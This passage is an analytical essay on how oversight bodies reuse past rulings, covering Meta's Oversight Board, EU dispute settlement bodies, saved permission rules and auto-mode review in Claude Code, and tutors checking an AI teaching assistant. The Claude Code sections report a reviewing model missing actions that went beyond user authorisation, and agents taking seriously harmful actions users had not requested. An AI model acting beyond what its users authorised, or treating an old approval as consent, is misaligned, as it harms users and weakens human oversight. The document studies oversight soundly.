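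The Board looks for cases with "precedential impact", and Meta refers cases that are significant and difficult, with strong arguments on both sides. Choosing such cases is a sensible use of a small body's time, but it raises Schauer's worry about untypical cases, because a principle the Board develops for an unusually hard post may work badly for millions of routine ones.

### Copying a decision to identical posts

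Meta has seven days to remove or restore the post that the Board ruled on. It must also check for "identical content with parallel context" and treat that content the same way if it has the technical and operational capacity.

Suppose the Board restored the photograph of the injured man from the earlier example. A newspaper's copy with a factual caption would probably get the same treatment. The same photograph with a joke about the victim would not, because the context differs. Nor would a different photograph taken in the same street. Software can find exact copies of an image fairly easily, but judging whether two contexts are parallel is harder.

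When a copy meets both conditions, almost nothing distinguishes it from the original, so it makes sense to apply the ruling automatically. However, Meta itself decides whether the conditions are met and whether it has the capacity to act. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) summarises Meta's response to the Board but does not include how many copies Meta found or changed, so readers cannot tell how many other posts a typical decision affects.

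### A recommendation that the Board kept repeating

One line of decisions concerns government requests that Meta remove posts. In July 2021 the Board overturned the removal of an Instagram post about the prison conditions of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. It recommended that Meta tell users when a removal follows a government request, and publish figures on requests that rely on Meta's own rules instead of national law. Two months later, in a case about a shared Al Jazeera post, it asked for a formal and transparent process for handling all such requests. In November 2022, in a case about a drill rap video that London's Metropolitan Police had asked Meta to review, it called for one standard way for officials everywhere to submit requests.

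The later panels reused a concern about government influence and made the remedy more specific each time. They were not copying an outcome, since the three posts had little in common. The repetition also suggests that Meta had not fully dealt with the problem after the first decision. If the recommendation had been binding, the later panels might have had less reason to return to it.

Turner credits the Board's guidance for the more specific notices Meta sends users when it removes their posts after a government formally reports a breach of local law. Notification rates for posts restricted under local law are now close to 100%. These notices are part of what the Board asked for more than four years earlier, but they do not cover posts that Meta removes under its own rules after an official complains, as happened with the rap video.

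### What the Board's totals measure

The Oversight Board handles very few cases. The numbering of its 2026 cases had passed 40 by June, according to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. It sometimes rules on similar posts together. One group covered four posts that showed graphic content to raise awareness, and another covered five removals of slurs that users had meant positively. Such groups should help later reviewers more than single cases, because reviewers can see which details varied without changing the result.

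The share of Meta's decisions that the Board overturns is a poor measure of Meta's accuracy. The Board chooses its cases, and every summary decision concerns a mistake that Meta has already corrected. More summary decisions would raise the share even if the number of Meta's mistakes stayed the same.

The record on recommendations is also hard to interpret. The Board issued more than 300 between 2020 and 2025, and Meta implemented about 75% of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. But Meta's progress updates combine similar recommendations from different cases, so a request that the Board made in three decisions could count as one success or three.

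### Dispute bodies whose rulings do not bind

EU users can take a dispute with any platform covered by the Digital Services Act (DSA) to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine. Users choose among those that handle their language, platform and type of dispute. Platforms must engage with the chosen body in good faith, but the body cannot impose its ruling on them.

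Under Article 21 of the DSA, a platform need not engage with a dispute if an earlier one about the same content, on the same ground, has already been resolved. This discourages users from trying one dispute settlement body after another until they win. It also means that a mistaken first ruling may be the last one, and that researchers can rarely compare two bodies' rulings on the same dispute.

The bodies' first reports show high rates of disagreement with platforms. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the bodies. Eder and Russo work for one of them, the German body User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation services. The table compares User Rights with the Irish body, using figures from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

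| | User Rights | Appeals Centre Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025 | April 2025 to March 2026 |
| Against the platform, all concluded cases | 84.4% | 88% |
| Against the platform, cases reviewed on the substance | 72.1% | 59% |
| Rulings available to the public | Anonymised decisions | Selected case studies |

The rates for all cases mostly reflect missing files. If a platform does not send the disputed post or other content, the body may rule for the user by default, as Appeals Centre Europe did in 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions. If its earlier figure of over three quarters, reported by Jahangir, includes many default decisions, that figure too is a poor guide to how often platforms are wrong.

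Even the rates for reviewed cases do not show that User Rights is stricter with platforms. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform followed its own policies and does not take disputes about illegal content, whereas the User Rights figure covers cases with a legal review. Gradoni and Ortolani observe in *Applicable Law in Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement* that the bodies seem to differ on which law they apply. The bodies also receive different disputes. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 70% of decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, but only 31% of those about misinformation. Two bodies with identical reviewers could therefore report very different overall rates if one received mostly hate speech disputes and the other mostly misinformation disputes.

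Technology companies worried about inconsistency before most of these data existed. CCIA, an industry trade association, asked for a framework to keep decisions consistent and stop users from shopping for a favourable body in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024). That request could serve platforms' interests, but the concern is reasonable. A noise audit of two bodies would show whether it is justified, though nobody seems to have published one.

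### What happens after a dispute ruling

The final treatment of the content matched User Rights' recommendation in 64.9% of cases. The rate was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. The disputes may differ, but a gap that large suggests that the influence of an advisory ruling depends heavily on the company receiving it. Appeals Centre Europe says platforms still do not send it consistent data on whether they follow its rulings.

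Platforms also seem slow to apply rulings to similar posts. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, a non-profit organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. Appeals Centre Europe had reviewed 20 of the disputes by the time of its report and ruled against Meta in every one, yet several of the comments were still up. The centre decides disputes one at a time and does not add general findings about policy. If earlier rulings do not make later ones easier to obtain, users and reviewers gain little from them.

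Such rulings would need careful sorting before anyone used them as precedents. Between 60% and 80% of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions were made without anyone reviewing the post. User Rights' anonymised decisions are more promising as precedents because they contain reasoning. Neither Eder and colleagues nor Appeals Centre Europe reports whether the bodies' reviewers look up earlier rulings.

Platforms themselves hold far more past rulings. Over two years, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to Commission figures in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026). These totals don't show whether similar complaints got similar answers, or whether the reversals were right.

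The same paper uses dispute bodies as an outside check on complaints that platforms rejected. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. The 52% rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because users can go to a dispute body without first complaining to the platform, and the rate does not separate default decisions from reviewed ones.

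### Stored approvals for AI agents

AI agents can apply an old approval without further human review. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is about to run a project's tests in manual mode, it shows the user the command. The user can approve it once, refuse it, or approve it and not be asked again. According to Anthropic's documentation, the last choice saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository, where the project's files are stored. Permission to edit files normally lapses when the session ends.

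A saved rule is a binding precedent that applies whenever the text of a new command matches, whatever the command now does. Suppose a user saves an approval for a command that runs tests, at a time when the tests use only sample data. Six months later, a colleague changes the tests so that they write to a live customer database. The text of the command hasn't changed, so it runs without a prompt. A reviewer who compared the facts of the two requests would notice the database, but nobody compares them because of the saved rule.

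Users can distinguish cases only in advance, through the rules they set. Rules that block a command override rules that require a prompt, which override rules that allow it, so a user can approve a broad group of commands and still require a prompt for some of them. Users can easily overrule earlier decisions by listing their saved rules and deleting any of them, which takes effect almost immediately. But they have to remember that a rule exists and suspect that it has become unsafe.

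Users can attach a comment when they approve or refuse a single action, but not when they save a rule. The longest-lasting approvals therefore have no recorded reasons. A short note on the rule, such as "sample data only", would let the user or a program check later whether the reason still held.

A log of past approvals would work differently, because whoever consulted it would still have to decide. Claude Code's "auto mode" gives some idea of the risks. In this mode, a second AI model reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user, and can see the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in an early 2026 test, the reviewing model missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

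In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Sometimes it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action, which stretched an advisory precedent too far. As Anthropic puts it, "one approval isn't a pattern". Anthropic does not report how many misses involved an earlier approval, and it has since changed the system.

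### How often users say yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high rate is not a fault in itself, since most of the commands are probably harmless, but it makes the log of past rulings almost useless as guidance. If a user were shown five rulings picked at random from the log, all five would be approvals about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). The user would learn little about the new request and might feel safer approving it.

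Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may judge more carefully when they see a whole plan instead of one command, or plans may need changing more often. Either way, decisions on plans would probably make better precedents than decisions on single commands, since approvals and rejections are both common.

To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was making the automated reviewer the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. However, these factors are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

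Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked through fastest, and Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If users behave like the testers, a log will record most dangerous commands as approved, with a larger share approved in long sessions.

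Over months of use, people seem to change how they supervise an agent, as well as how much. Anthropic found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. They apparently moved from ruling on each request to watching the work and stepping in. Anthropic notes that some of the difference may come from users adjusting the default settings to their taste. People who never trusted the agent may also have stopped using it.

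Many users have also turned approvals into standing rules. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that let some shell commands, which control the computer directly, run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed almost anything. Anthropic does not report how often saved rules approve an action or how often users delete them, so the number of decisions based on an old approval is unknown.

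In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default. Auto mode sets aside the broadest saved rules but keeps narrow ones in force, in effect overruling a whole class of precedents at once. People now rule on fewer actions, though manual approval returns if the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude can also ask the user directly. Future logs of human approvals will therefore contain fewer routine requests and more difficult ones, so comparing their approval rates with the old 97% would be misleading.

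### Eight tutors and an AI teaching assistant

Approval rates are a poor guide to what reviewers think of the work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant that helped 159 students in a university statistics course. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and gave feedback on the assistant's answers. The tutors reviewed conversations afterwards, whether or not anything had gone wrong, so these were not escalated decisions. But like moderators, they had to apply a vague standard to many similar cases.

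The tutors found the work repetitive and were unsure what the assistant was supposed to do. One reported noticing a problem in one conversation and then, in another, seeing it "as the opposite". This is close to occasion noise, although the study did not measure how often it happened. Another tutor wanted more guidance so that all the tutors would judge alike.

After two months, Faas and colleagues added a page where tutors could share a conversation with a comment. Tutors valued it, and some had already been exchanging anonymised conversations privately. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people who had checked an AI grading system also wanted to exchange views with other overseers. Reviewers may therefore build an informal collection of precedents even if their organisation does not provide one.

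The conversations in such a collection will not be typical. One tutor shared interesting conversations and another shared funny or crazy ones, so a newcomer who learned from the page would see few ordinary cases. Tutors also asked for a way to group similar conversations and give feedback on them together. That would save time and expose contradictions, but a mistaken judgment would apply to every conversation in the group.

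Faas and colleagues used the tutors' feedback once, to rewrite the assistant's instructions so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints. Tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered, because they could not see its effect on later answers. People who doubt this have little reason to write careful rulings for others to reuse. The study cannot show that sharing cases improved anyone's judgment, because it had only eight tutors, changed several parts of the interface at once, and did not measure accuracy or agreement.

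### What the records reveal

These systems record a great deal about outcomes but much less about whether reviewers agree or repeat mistakes.

| System | Agreement between reviewers | Reversal | Reuse of rulings | Discovery of old mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Decisions include dissenting views | A new panel can rehear a case before publication | Decisions cite precedents, but Turner gives no count of identical posts changed | No set procedure |
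| EU dispute bodies | No comparison on the same disputes | Users can still go to court | Some decisions published, but no data on whether reviewers consult them | No figures in the two reports compared above |
| Claude Code | Usually one user per request | Users can delete saved rules | Share of users with saved rules, but not how often the rules apply | Anthropic re-examined some sessions |
| Tutors | Not measured | None reported | Shared conversations, not counted | Not measured |

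When the full Oversight Board sends a case to a new panel, two panels consider the same post. The Board could easily report how often the second panel reaches a different result, which would be the most useful figure on agreement. Its bylaws do not require annual reports to include this figure or the number of cases sent to a new panel. The figure would cover only drafts that a majority of members had doubts about, and the second panel would know that the first panel's draft had raised doubts. By comparison, the public Reddit logs at least show every time one moderator reversed another.

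Anthropic's review of old sessions comes closest to a search for past mistakes. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade how much harm each action could do and how clearly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different kinds of work, so the difference does not prove that manual approval caused more harm. The sample also leaves out everything the safety systems failed to flag.

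Anthropic does not report whether any of those harmful actions ran because of a saved rule. An organisation that kept the date and source of each approval could trace every harmful action back to the ruling that allowed it, then check what else the same ruling had allowed.
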